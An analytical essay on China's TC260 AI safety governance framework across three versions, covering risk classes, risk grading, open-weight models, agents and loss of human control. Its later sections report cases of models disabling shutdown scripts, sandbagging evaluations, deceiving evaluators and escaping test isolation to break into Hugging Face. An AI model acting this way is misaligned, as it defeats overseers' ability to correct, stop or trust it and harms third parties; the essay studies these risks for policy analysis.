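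The same method produced some odder pairings. The table's only technical measure for driverless car accidents and errors in medical diagnosis is tracing end use to prevent the manufacture of weapons. The table matches new attitudes to having children with filtered training data and emergency controls. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, it lists protecting the model from tampering, which would not stop a criminal from using an intact model to attack somebody else. Even for weapons misuse, it does not list excluding weapons data from training, because that measure belongs to the data subsection. Since so many of the pairings fit poorly, one more poor fit is weak evidence of how much TC260 cared about a particular risk.

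The mismatch is better evidence of how far the committee's technical work had progressed. TC260 could have written a third measure under ethics for systems that resist human control, but in September 2024 it had none to offer. Soon after the release, *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter issue from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for "frontier" risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. For discrimination, by contrast, TC260 could draw on the 2023 measures and its own testing requirements for generative AI.

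Some of the document's other passages bear on loss of control, though the table doesn't connect them with it. TC260's governance measures included research on explaining AI decisions and correcting errors in them, partly to prevent malicious consequences from unintended decisions. The Chinese text refers to malicious behaviour (恶意行为), which comes closer to the idea of a system acting against people. TC260 matched this research with the risks of models and algorithms. It also called for emergency plans, drills and sharing information about incidents, which it matched with the risks of computing systems.

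The framework's plainest language about control is in its advice to users in key areas. Under this advice, AI products should operate with human authorisation and remain subject to human control. Users should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, record when they reject its decisions, and be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident. One strength of this advice is that a hospital or power company could follow it without knowing how AI works. But users know less about a model's hidden abilities than its developer does, and TC260 gave developers no equivalent instruction to keep a model under human control while they build it.

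The guidance for developers does include a point on "alignment algorithms", in the same item as the instruction to assess bias. Alignment means making a system's behaviour match human values or intentions, and researchers who study loss of control regard it as central. TC260 wanted reliable alignment methods so that "value and ethical risks" would stay controllable. It classifies both discrimination and AI that escapes control as ethical risks, so a development team could reasonably read the item as covering both. The item is too short to show whether TC260 intended this.

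### Three proposals that matter for advanced AI

TC260's most promising proposal, in the first governance measure, was to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. These systems would need safety protections from design through to maintenance. Unlike the CAC's existing filing rules, the threshold would take account of how powerful a system is. TC260 also did not limit registration to services offered to the public, so on its face it could cover a model that a company uses only internally.

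TC260 set no figure for the threshold, and it is unclear what the threshold would measure. The Chinese term 推理能力 can refer to a model's ability to reason or to the capacity for running a trained model (inference). The official translation uses "reasoning", while Asia Growth Partners uses "inference". The official translation also joins the two criteria with "and", while the consultancy uses "or". A system that reasons very well on modest hardware might have to register under one reading but not the other.

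The law firm DLA Piper and the news service MLex interpreted the registration proposal differently. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reads it as a plan to require official assessment and approval before market release only for systems above the thresholds or in certain industries. The firm presents this as a possible relaxation because it describes the existing approach as requiring approval for all AI systems. TC260 wrote only that systems should register (登记备案, to register and file), and version 1.0 has no provision for the new register to replace the existing filings. MLex describes the proposal as a record-filing requirement, which is closer to the wording. The difference between filing and approval may be small in practice, since MLex also notes that developers of large models already have to complete a filing before they can offer a service.

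Version 1.0 also has two proposals against weapons misuse. One is that developers should strictly screen their training data to keep out sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Because the screening happens before training, it would still offer protection after the model leaves its developer's control. The proposal's weakness is that TC260 did not define "sensitive". Much of the knowledge behind such weapons is ordinary chemistry and biology that a useful scientific model needs, and a capable model may work out some of what its developers removed.

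The other proposal was to improve the ability to trace the end use of AI systems. "End use" and "dual-use items" are terms from export control, where officials follow a machine tool or a chemical to its buyer. A company can do something similar by monitoring how customers use a model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model for anyone to download. Yet TC260 also recommended, in its measure on supply chains, making AI technologies open source. It did not discuss how a developer could do both, and it gave no date or responsible agency for tracing use or registering powerful systems.

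### First reactions

In the weeks after the release, commentators focused on different parts of the list. China Media Project called AI's bid for control the "final flourish" on a long list of risks that many experts around the world would recognise, but gave more space to present problems such as false output, poisoned data and the leaking of state secrets. *AI Safety in China #17* credited TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", among which it counted loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. "Substantial" fairly describes the treatment of the three subjects together, but is generous for loss of control alone, which the framework covers in a single sentence.

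DLA Piper reproduced the full classification for its clients without commenting on loss of control. It focused on training data, because China's rules on consent and on the export of important data might force foreign developers to keep servers in the country. The firm correctly observed that TC260 had classified risks without grading them, whereas the European Union's AI Act has four levels of risk with different duties for each. TC260 called for a grading system in version 1.0 but didn't supply one. The firm also linked the text to the screening of material inconsistent with socialist ideology, but this claim has less support. Other Chinese rules require such screening, and version 1.0 mentions "ideological security", but its official English text never mentions socialism.

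State media treated the release as cybersecurity news. The headlines of Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) and Qiu's China Daily report, *Governance framework promotes AI security* (2024), both used "security" where TC260's translators had written "safety". Qiu reported TC260's hope for a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem and quoted an executive from a network security company on how AI can detect cyber threats. The article mentions neither discrimination nor loss of human control. Because it is a short news item, the omission proves little about official thinking, but a Chinese reader could easily have followed the launch without learning that either subject was on the list.

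The sharpest criticism concerned enforcement. China Media Project described version 1.0 as a roadmap or "even a wishlist", and noted that TC260 wanted AI to be explainable while admitting that this needed more research. It argued that enforcing existing rules could matter more than new suggestions. Despite the CAC's rules on synthetic media, some large video companies were removing the AI labels for paying subscribers, and the authorities seemed to be ignoring it. If regulators had not got companies to comply with a duty as simple and visible as labelling, voluntary advice on harder problems was unlikely to do better without further rules.

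### Two classes of risk, not three

Several later accounts describe version 1.0 as though it already had the third class of risk that TC260 introduced in 2025. Geopolitechs divides the risks in version 1.0 into inherent, application and derivative. It lists lost jobs, the electricity use of data centres, students losing their creativity through reliance on AI, and AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as derivative risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the 2024 and 2025 versions together as covering inherent, application-based and "societal" risks, and names both TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT/CC as publishers.

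The official 2024 text divides risks into two classes, inherent and application, and its cover names only TC260 as publisher. It doesn't mention the electricity use of data centres or the creativity of students. It covers employment only through changing attitudes to work and a general reference to new "production tools and relations", which Sheehan and Singer call brief and ambiguous. It lists AI's self-awareness as part of an ethical risk in the application class. Geopolitechs also puts flaws in chips and software among the application risks, whereas TC260 listed software defects and the supply of chips as inherent risks in version 1.0.

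SESEC, which compared the two versions, records derivative risks as an addition in version 2.0. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, another China Daily report, also says that the category appeared then "for the first time". The error of reading the later scheme back into 2024 makes it seem that TC260 had always treated loss of control as a wider effect of AI on society, when version 1.0 listed it under ethics, next to discrimination.

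## Version 2.0, September 2025: a third class of risks and five grades

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It keeps the classes of inherent and application risks and adds a third, derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and human control. Loss of control moved into this new class. Version 2.0 also introduces five risk grades and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control.

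According to Jiang, TC260 wrote in the preface that it updated the framework because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had become much more capable. Developers had also released small, efficient models that made it far easier for others to run their own AI systems. TC260 expanded its treatment of loss of control, which is a greater concern with more capable models, and of misuse, which is harder to prevent when models are freely available.

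### Derivative risks

SESEC describes the new class as the effects of adopting AI on a large scale. These effects can occur without a faulty model or a malicious user. For example, if thousands of companies install software that works as intended and then need fewer clerks, the labour market changes. Version 1.0 had only a few items on this kind of harm, mostly under ethics.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Derivative risk in version 2.0 |
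|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Changing attitudes to work, under ethics | Falling demand for traditional labour |
| Resources | Not listed | Heavier use of electricity, land and water |
| Discrimination | Under ethics, with other items on models, data and content | Amplified bias |
| Education and creativity | Changing attitudes to education, under ethics | Weaker independent learning, research and creative ability |
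| Research ethics | Not listed | New risks in fields such as biology and genetics |
| Human-like AI | Not listed | Emotional dependence that shapes what users do |
| Social order | Under ethics | Upheaval in industry and in views on work, childbirth and education |
| Loss of control | Under ethics | AI competing with humans for control |

The item on jobs changed most in substance. TC260 now argues that labour loses value as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy, and it expects "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Sheehan and Singer call this a marked upgrade on the vague passage in version 1.0. The forecast is bolder than the common one that AI will replace some jobs and create others. It also fits awkwardly into a document that pairs risks with technical countermeasures, because testing or filtering a model will not restore demand for labour.

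The item on resources has a similar difficulty. TC260 blames part of the strain on "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure", or how people plan and build data centres. Planners and investors would have to fix this more than AI developers would.

Emotional dependence is easier for developers to act on, because they decide how affectionate a companion chatbot sounds and whether it urges people to stay. TC260 warns that products designed for human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent and so influence their behaviour. Its concern about research ethics is that AI makes biological information more widely accessible.

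Discrimination is an odd member of the class because its harm can be seen before AI is widely adopted. If hiring software rejects a woman because it learned from an employer who preferred men, she is harmed immediately. The effect widens when many employers use similar software and the same groups lose out everywhere. TC260 very likely kept a separate item on biased models among the inherent risks in version 2.0, since both version 1.0 and version 3.0 have one.

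### The heading over loss of control

Version 2.0 lists loss of control as a derivative risk, and most likely still treats it as an ethical one. SESEC describes the new class as covering jobs, resources and "ethical concerns". The law scholar Wen Yuheng later said in 杭州网 that it covered employment and ethics. In version 1.0, the ethics heading covered discrimination, the social order and loss of control. All three went into the derivative class, so TC260 probably moved them as a group. The evidence isn't conclusive, because SESEC's examples of ethical concerns are bias, education and innovation, and Jiang discusses loss of control without calling it ethical.

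Loss of control fits better in the new class than it did among the application risks, because a derivative risk can arise without anyone being at fault. But the class still covers only risks that arise from applying AI, and a laboratory could lose control of a model during training or internal testing, before anyone had applied it.

Version 2.0 kept the 2024 description of how control might be lost, with the same steps from acquiring resources to competing with humans for control, but added that these steps might follow sudden "leaps" in intelligence. TC260 said only that it could not rule out such a leap. A leap would leave developers much less time than gradual improvement to notice early signs and correct them, so they would need to have their controls ready beforehand.

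### Open-weight models and weapons knowledge

In version 1.0, TC260 encouraged open source but listed the spread of flaws through model reuse as an application risk. Version 2.0 deals more fully with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. TC260 warned that a defect in a popular model can pass into the products other companies build from it, and may get worse in the process. It also warned that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

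Sheehan and Singer regard this as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. That description is fair for the passage on criminals but less so for the one on inherited flaws. The countermeasure is stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models and from foundation models (the general-purpose models on which developers base other products), which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

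The assessment might help a hospital that builds a product on a defective model. It does little to stop criminals, who can retrain a model that has no defects and may prefer to. A stricter measure would test what criminals could do with a model and withhold the weights if the results were bad. That would be in tension with the Chinese government's general support for open models, which may be why TC260 limited the measure to assessing flaws.

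Version 2.0 explains in more detail how AI could help people make weapons. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents and give the model what they find to use in its answer. TC260 feared that terrorists could use both the model's training and this retrieval to learn how to design and make such weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed Chinese acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both military and civilian uses.

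One countermeasure, as in version 1.0, is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. However, a model can still summarise a document it was never trained on if a search retrieves it. A provider could restrict the documents that its own service searches, or check the answers before users see them. But users of an open-weight model can connect it to any documents they like and switch off the checks, so the passages on open models and on weapons describe parts of the same problem.

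TC260 called the weapons item "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Here, people lose control over who learns something, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Counting uses of "loss of control" in version 2.0 would therefore overestimate how much of the document concerns AI that escapes human direction.

### Human control and the trustworthy AI appendix

Version 2.0 adds a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, to the four from 2024. A new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", develops it. Human control comes first in the appendix, which says developers and operators should build a control system into critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The appendix also covers value alignment. Like the rest of the framework, it is only guidance, although Jiang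 writes that it "mandates" both human control and value alignment.

This fills part of a gap in version 1.0, whose clearest advice on human control was for users such as hospitals and power companies. The principle now extends to the system itself. It is less clear what final authority would mean in practice. A recruiter who has an afternoon to approve a ranking of 5,000 job applicants formally makes the final decision, but will probably accept nearly all of the software's choices. The problem is harder with an autonomous agent that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour, because having a person approve each one would remove most of the reason for using it.

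For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker, in the usual sense, cuts a system off automatically when some measurement passes a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. It works even when no staff are watching. One-click control gives a person a simple way to step in, including when the problem is one that nobody thought to measure.

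The stop button and the automatic limit are more specific than the emergency controls that version 1.0 recommended for key sectors, but they would not be enough for the danger that TC260 describes. Operators can switch off a system on their own computers, but not any copies it has already made elsewhere. An automatic limit works only if someone has decided in advance what to measure, such as unexpected network connections or attempts to gain new permissions. The Tsinghua CISS glossary describes a broader sense of control in ordinary Chinese usage, in which people must be able to assess a thing clearly and accurately and correct its course. A stop button is a last resort for when assessment and correction have both failed.

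TC260 also reorganized its practical advice. Version 1.0 addressed developers, service providers and users separately, while version 2.0 follows an AI system through research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in version 2.0 and considers them much more detailed than before. However, version 1.0 already had 35 points of advice, including one of the examples Geopolitechs gives, the ability to return to an earlier version of a system.

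The new arrangement makes it easier to see when to act. Before deployment, for instance, a company should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and during operation it should keep logs and watermark the system's output. TC260 also recommended using deepfake detection tools when courts collect evidence and governments publish information. Timing matters a good deal for loss of control, because a developer can look for dangerous abilities before release but can't recall an open-weight model afterwards.

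### How the grading works

Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI *systems*, according to SESEC. Version 2.0 adds a way of grading *risks*. A risk grade can change with how a system is used, whereas the system's own grade would not. The same model might present a low risk when it drafts advertisements and a much higher one when a hospital uses it to recommend treatment.

An assessor first considers the application scenario, meaning what the system is for and what depends on it, then the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The level of intelligence should separate a program that sorts forms from a system that plans and acts for itself. Together, these factors determine which of five risk levels applies: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The grade is meant to match safety measures to the risk, so that a small, simple application doesn't carry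 the same burden as a powerful one that millions of people use.

TC260 left much of the detail to sector regulators, who are to adapt the method to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme still "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The CAC's announcement, as translated by Geopolitechs, is similarly modest and refers to "exploring" grading methods. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject.

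### Grading a hiring model and an autonomous agent

Suppose a recruitment platform sells software that ranks job applications and favours men from large cities. The scenario is serious because people's livelihoods depend on it, although nobody is in physical danger. The level of intelligence is low, since the software only compares new applications with old ones. The scale is very large because thousands of employers use the software.

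The second case is a personal agent that a phone maker installs on tens of millions of phones. It reads messages, books travel and makes payments without asking the owner to approve each step. The scenario involves money and private information, the level of intelligence is high, and the scale is again very large.

On any sensible reading, the agent should receive at least as high a grade as the hiring software. "Major" seems reasonable for the agent and "considerable" for the software, but the exact grades depend on how an assessor combines the factors, and neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a formula. The scores in this table are invented to show the difference a formula would make. They run from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious).

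| | Hiring software | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 3 | 3 |
| Level of intelligence | 1 | 4 |
| Scale of use | 5 | 5 |
| Grade by the average | 3, considerable | 4, major |
| Grade by the highest score | 5, extremely serious | 5, extremely serious |

If the assessor averages the scores, the hiring software's simplicity lowers its overall score. If the highest score decides, simplicity makes no difference and the two cases score the same. There are reasonable arguments for both methods. Averaging stops one factor from deciding the result, but a low score on one factor can hide a serious problem with another.

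The grade also depends on who assigns it. The platform would count everyone who applies through its software. A single employer with two hundred applicants a year would count only those, and could reasonably grade the same product "low" or "moderate". The phone maker and a shop that lets the agent place orders could likewise grade the agent differently.

A more basic problem is that none of the three factors describes a system's faults. A fair hiring model and a discriminatory one could have the same scenario, level of intelligence and number of users, and so get the same grade. So could an agent with a reliable off switch and one without. This makes sense if the grade only determines how carefully to test a system, but much less if it is meant to measure the remaining danger, because finding or fixing discrimination would not change any of the three factors.

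### One scale for different harms

A common scale needs a way to convert one kind of harm into another. China already has such a scale for workplace accidents, under a 2007 State Council regulation. Thirty deaths, a hundred serious injuries or direct losses of 100 million yuan each put an accident in the highest of four levels. Officials can apply those figures even if people dispute them. It would be much harder to decide how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one leak of medical records, and harder still to compare either with a small chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI.

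Likelihood makes the comparison harder. The discrimination in the hiring example is already happening, and statisticians can measure it by comparing results for men and women. There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a probability. Likelihood is not one of TC260's three factors, so assessors would have to consider it as part of the scenario factor or leave it out.

The top level, "extremely serious", also covers a wide range of harms. It would surely include both a failure that cuts off a province's electricity for a day and the permanent loss of human control, even though the second is clearly worse.

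The scheme is defensible in practice because a short-staffed regulator has to compare unlike harms anyway when deciding where to send its inspectors, and a shared scale at least makes that choice visible. Two applications with the same grade can still receive different tests. The hiring software needs tests for unequal treatment, while the agent needs tests of whether people can interrupt it. Used this way, the grade determines how much scrutiny a system receives, and the risk classification determines what kind.

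Sector regulators could make the levels more useful by defining them for their own fields, but the levels would then be harder to compare across fields. A banking regulator and a health regulator, for example, might define "major" differently.

Counting the level of intelligence towards the grade favours the concerns of AI safety over those of AI ethics, because crude software that treats people unfairly will tend to score lower than an advanced system in the same setting. Counting the scale of use can have the opposite effect. A laboratory's most advanced model may have only a few hundred users, all of them employees, so its grade could be modest at the stage when loss of control is the main worry.

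Grading is least suited to several of the derivative risks that TC260 added in the same document. An assessor grades one application at a time, but electricity use and falling demand for labour are the combined effects of thousands of applications, each of which might be low risk by itself. Assessors could check every application and still not examine the total effect.

### How experts read version 2.0

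Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. In a Chinese commentary that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy. Hong's examples were AI used to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Hong also read the new governance principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival.

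Version 1.0 already included both of Hong's examples, but loss of control was the last item on a list of risks, and version 2.0 made preventing it a general principle. Hong's claim is accurate if "policy" means guidance that officials may later turn into rules, but too strong if it means that Chinese developers now have a legal duty to prevent an AI takeover.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the CAC's website, describing a "major leap" in the logic of governance from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote that the new class of risks extends AI safety beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. Wang said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and the survival of humanity,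 and did not suggest that these might conflict.

Commentaries of this kind usually support the document they explain, and Sheehan and Singer caution that they are an imperfect guide to later regulation. But these commentaries do show that respected Chinese experts could present human extinction as a proper subject for a cybersecurity standards committee, and that the CAC was willing to publish the argument. The official statement at the release was blander, with a CNCERT/CC official telling China Daily about balancing innovation with governance and deepening consensus on "AI safety, ethics and governance". SESEC's summary for European standards specialists covers the grading and the new life-cycle advice but doesn't mention loss of control.

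Sheehan and Singer ask how the Communist Party ranks the "nearly thirty risks" in version 2.0. The five grades don't show this, because they apply to particular uses of AI and don't rank risks such as discrimination and loss of control against each other. Sheehan and Singer look instead at China's binding rules, where privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have been secondary to control of political content. They don't expect that order to change. They interpret the new attention to open models, weapons and human control as an attempt to anticipate larger-scale dangers.

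Overall, they judge that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. But they think the detailed work on risks and countermeasures may be starting to give substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. The best evidence for this is the grading scheme and the control mechanisms, which other bodies can turn into standards and tests. The countermeasures for open models are evidence against it, because TC260 identified a serious danger there but proposed little to reduce it.

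## Version 3.0, September 2026: AI agents and the prevention of loss of control

TC260 kept the three classes of inherent, application and derivative risks in version 3.0, but changed what belongs in them. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out using other software. TC260 also divided loss of control between two classes. A model that deceives its evaluators, hides its abilities or refuses instructions is now an inherent risk, like a biased algorithm, while AI escaping human control is still a derivative risk.

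### The preface and the four "questions of the era"

TC260 attributed the update to a change in what AI products do. Over the previous year, it wrote, models had become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complicated problems. Companies had built them into work assistants, personal assistants and phones with their own agents, which people could use without special skills. The immediate dangers TC260 saw were that attackers could automate and scale up cyberattacks, and that faults in computer networks could spread into the physical world.

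The preface also gives a longer-term warning about AI that speeds up its own development. TC260 wrote that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build a better one still. It urged people to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what they can foresee and control. Americans were discussing the same idea that month. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), an essay published four days before the framework, describes many recent conversations with people who work on AI about how close recursive self-improvement was.

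In version 2.0, TC260 said only that it could not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, but in version 3.0 it presented self-acceleration as already visible. The version 3.0 preface includes no example or measurement to support this, and TC260 leaves open whether people will lose control as a result.

TC260 also wrote that the framework seeks the right answers to the four "questions of the era" (时代之问), but did not list them or say who posed them. They come from Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi asked how people should live with machines that think, how to ensure 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap in access keeps widening. He called these questions 时代之问, and state television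 repeated the label in *焦点访谈｜从这场大会，读懂人工智能“时代之问”的中国答案* (2026), a programme about the conference. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, said on the programme that researchers everywhere need to consider the questions.

TC260 also took its opening sentence word for word from the Chinese text of Xi's speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (习, 2026). The last sentence of its fifth principle, also copied word for word, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The principle on international cooperation copies another passage, but it names the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body in Shanghai, where Xi stressed the role of the United Nations.

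Xi's speech may itself have taken some vocabulary from TC260. Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险), and TC260 had used both Chinese terms for its classes of risk since 2025. The English text of the speech translates 衍生 as "secondary", which may be why TC260's translators now use "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

The sentences borrowed from the speech show that human control of AI has support at the top of the party, which helps any official who wants to act on it. They are poor evidence of what the committee thinks, because a body working under the CAC would be unlikely to ignore such a speech. The technical items in the classification are better evidence because they have no counterpart in the speech.

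### Loss of control and catastrophic risk in the principles

The fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, dates from version 2.0. In version 3.0 it refers specifically to agents. TC260 now includes out-of-control agent behaviour among the "prominent risks" (突出风险) it wants to prevent.

In the introduction to the principles, TC260 calls for active study of consensus rules (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. The proposal is cautious, because it asks only for study and does not say which risks count as catastrophic, whose consent the rules would need or what a developer should do in the meantime. The clause comes near the end of a long sentence that still makes innovation the first task, as in 2024. It is useful in practice because Chinese officials and researchers can now cite an official text if they want to discuss such rules with foreign counterparts.

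The first principle calls for prompt action on several kinds of risk, including risks to human survival. It also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision and are allowed to make and correct mistakes. This approach suits products whose failures are small and reversible, but it is harder to apply to a model that might escape its test environment, because the first mistake could affect outsiders.

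### New headings for agents, robots and cyberattacks

TC260 placed agents first among the application risks and listed four items under them. A personal agent that books a business trip could face all four. If the company manages the agent's identity and permissions badly, a thief could steal its login, or the agent could spend money without authorisation. The agent could misunderstand the request, or an attacker could redirect it to a different goal. A booking service it uses could give it false data. Its long-term memory could leak passport details or store corrupted information that leads to bad decisions later.

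Most of these are familiar problems in computer security, and engineers can reduce them by limiting permissions, checking outside tools and controlling what the agent remembers. The new difficulty is that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Zhong Yan (2026) made this point in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Even if everything people say to an AI system is safe, Zhong wrote, the system may combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route that its designers never imagined. Chinese AI rules have put the most emphasis on controls such as filters for forbidden text, which would not catch this.

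The next heading covers embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, such as a robot or a driverless vehicle. Interference or a sudden change of light can mislead its sensors, and a model's false output or faulty hardware can injure people. TC260 also includes companionship and care, where users may mistake a machine for a person, become emotionally dependent on it or be manipulated. It blames these harms partly on a lack of ethical rules, so an ethical problem now appears among the physical dangers of robots. In warehouses or on roads, one machine that goes out of control (失控) can also disrupt a whole group.

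Cyberattacks had one item in version 1.0 and now have their own heading. TC260 warns that people with little skill can launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known attack patterns may fail. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system on its own initiative.

Chinese security specialists had made similar arguments at an industry conference that summer. According to *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Economic Daily, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that defenders who react to each attack will always be too slow against groups of agents. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said the Mythos model had made finding software vulnerabilities about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth of what it had been.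 Zhou sells security products and benefits from alarm, but vendors weren't the only ones concerned about attack speed.

Appendix 2, a framework for managing the risks of agents, takes up nine pages of the Chinese text. The appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI together take up about five, and the list of derivative risks about two. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, but they suggest that the drafters put a good deal of their effort into products that companies were already selling.

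### Deception as an inherent risk

The most important change for loss of control is in item 2.1.1(d), 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour that deviates from expectations"). TC260 wrote that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

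In version 1.0, TC260 imagined AI acquiring resources, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In the new item, the model breaks rules only because doing so helps with its task, and there is no mention of self-awareness or a wish for power. Zhong explained the same idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes ever more material, land and energy for paperclips, but without malice. This account is more useful to developers than version 1.0's because they can look for rule-breaking in ordinary tasks.

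The item's phrase about refusing a user's instructions is too broad. It also covers a model that refuses to help someone make a weapon, which its developer probably trained it to do. The rest of the item suggests that TC260 meant refusals that break the rules, but a tester who took the phrase literally could count a working safeguard as a fault.

A risk's class also helps determine which countermeasures apply, since TC260 groups its technical measures by class. Version 1.0 listed only one measure for loss of control, which was emergency controls in key sectors. Deception is now classed as an inherent risk, so the laboratory itself would have to look for it and correct it while building the model. TC260 also lists unreliable safety mechanisms among the model risks, in item 2.1.1(b). It attributes them partly to insufficient "safety alignment" during training, which leaves a model without a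 firm grasp of the rules it should follow.

That item criticises both closed and open models. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. Users of an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. This account of open models is franker than the one in version 2.0, where TC260 emphasised inherited flaws, because it acknowledges that users can deliberately undo the safeguards.

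Algorithmic bias, at 2.1.2(b), comes two items after deceptive behaviour. TC260 attributes it to preferences that developers introduce, deliberately or not, when they choose and weight an algorithm's features. Poor or unvaried training data can have the same effect. Version 1.0 listed discrimination and loss of control next to each other under ethics, and version 3.0 lists a form of each, algorithmic bias and deceptive behaviour, close together as technical faults. TC260 also connects the two subjects in item 2.1.3(a), where it says that false or biased training data can interfere with aligning a model's values.

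Developers can test for both bias and deceptive behaviour before release, but bias is much easier to test for. To find bias in software that ranks job applicants, a tester can submit matched applications from men and women and compare the scores. A model that hides its abilities may pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. TC260 also gave deceptive behaviour a box with reported cases, while bias has only a short paragraph.

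### Where escape from human control belongs

TC260 explains its three classes of risk by describing AI in three ways. AI is an information technology, so its models, data and computing systems inevitably have flaws, which are inherent risks. It is also a tool that people can misuse, which produces application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects society, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control (脱离人类控制). TC260 calls these wider effects derivative risks.

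The Tsinghua CISS glossary makes a similar distinction between a machine departing from human wishes and people losing the ability to direct it. A model can misbehave while its operators can still switch it off. TC260 did not give this as its reason for the division, but it makes the division easier to understand.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because TC260 also put some forms of the problem among the application risks:

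| Place in version 3.0 | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1(d) | A model breaks rules, deceives evaluators, hides abilities or refuses instructions | Inherent |
| 2.2.1(b) | An agent misreads its user's intention or departs from the planned path | Application |
| 2.2.2(d) | One robot or vehicle goes out of control and disrupts others | Application |
| 2.2.3(c) | An agent with a legitimate task attacks another system on its own initiative | Application |
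| Introduction to the classification | AI escapes human control | Derivative |

A single series of events could involve all three classes of risk. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model can break into computers. The model deliberately does badly, and the laboratory releases it. A company then gives the model access to its network, and the model attacks a supplier's system to finish a task. If the model also copies itself to other machines and nobody can stop it, people have lost control in the fullest sense. In the framework's list, the laboratory would look under inherent risks, the company under application risks and the government probably under derivative risks.

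This arrangement lets the laboratory act on hidden abilities without having to accept any theory about an AI takeover. The drawback is that each organisation could deal with the item addressed to it and leave the connection between the stages to somebody else.

### The boxed examples and the break-in at Hugging Face

The box beside item 2.1.1(d) covers "unexpected autonomous behaviour" and refers to industry reports without naming a company or model. In some cases, a model told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Other models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. TC260 also describes models that, to get higher test scores, used flaws in their test environment to escape isolation and broke into real systems outside it.

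That last case is much like the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In Zhong's account, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had relaxed the usual safety limits to measure the models' full ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models used a vulnerability to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam hall to look for the answers in the teacher's drawers. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

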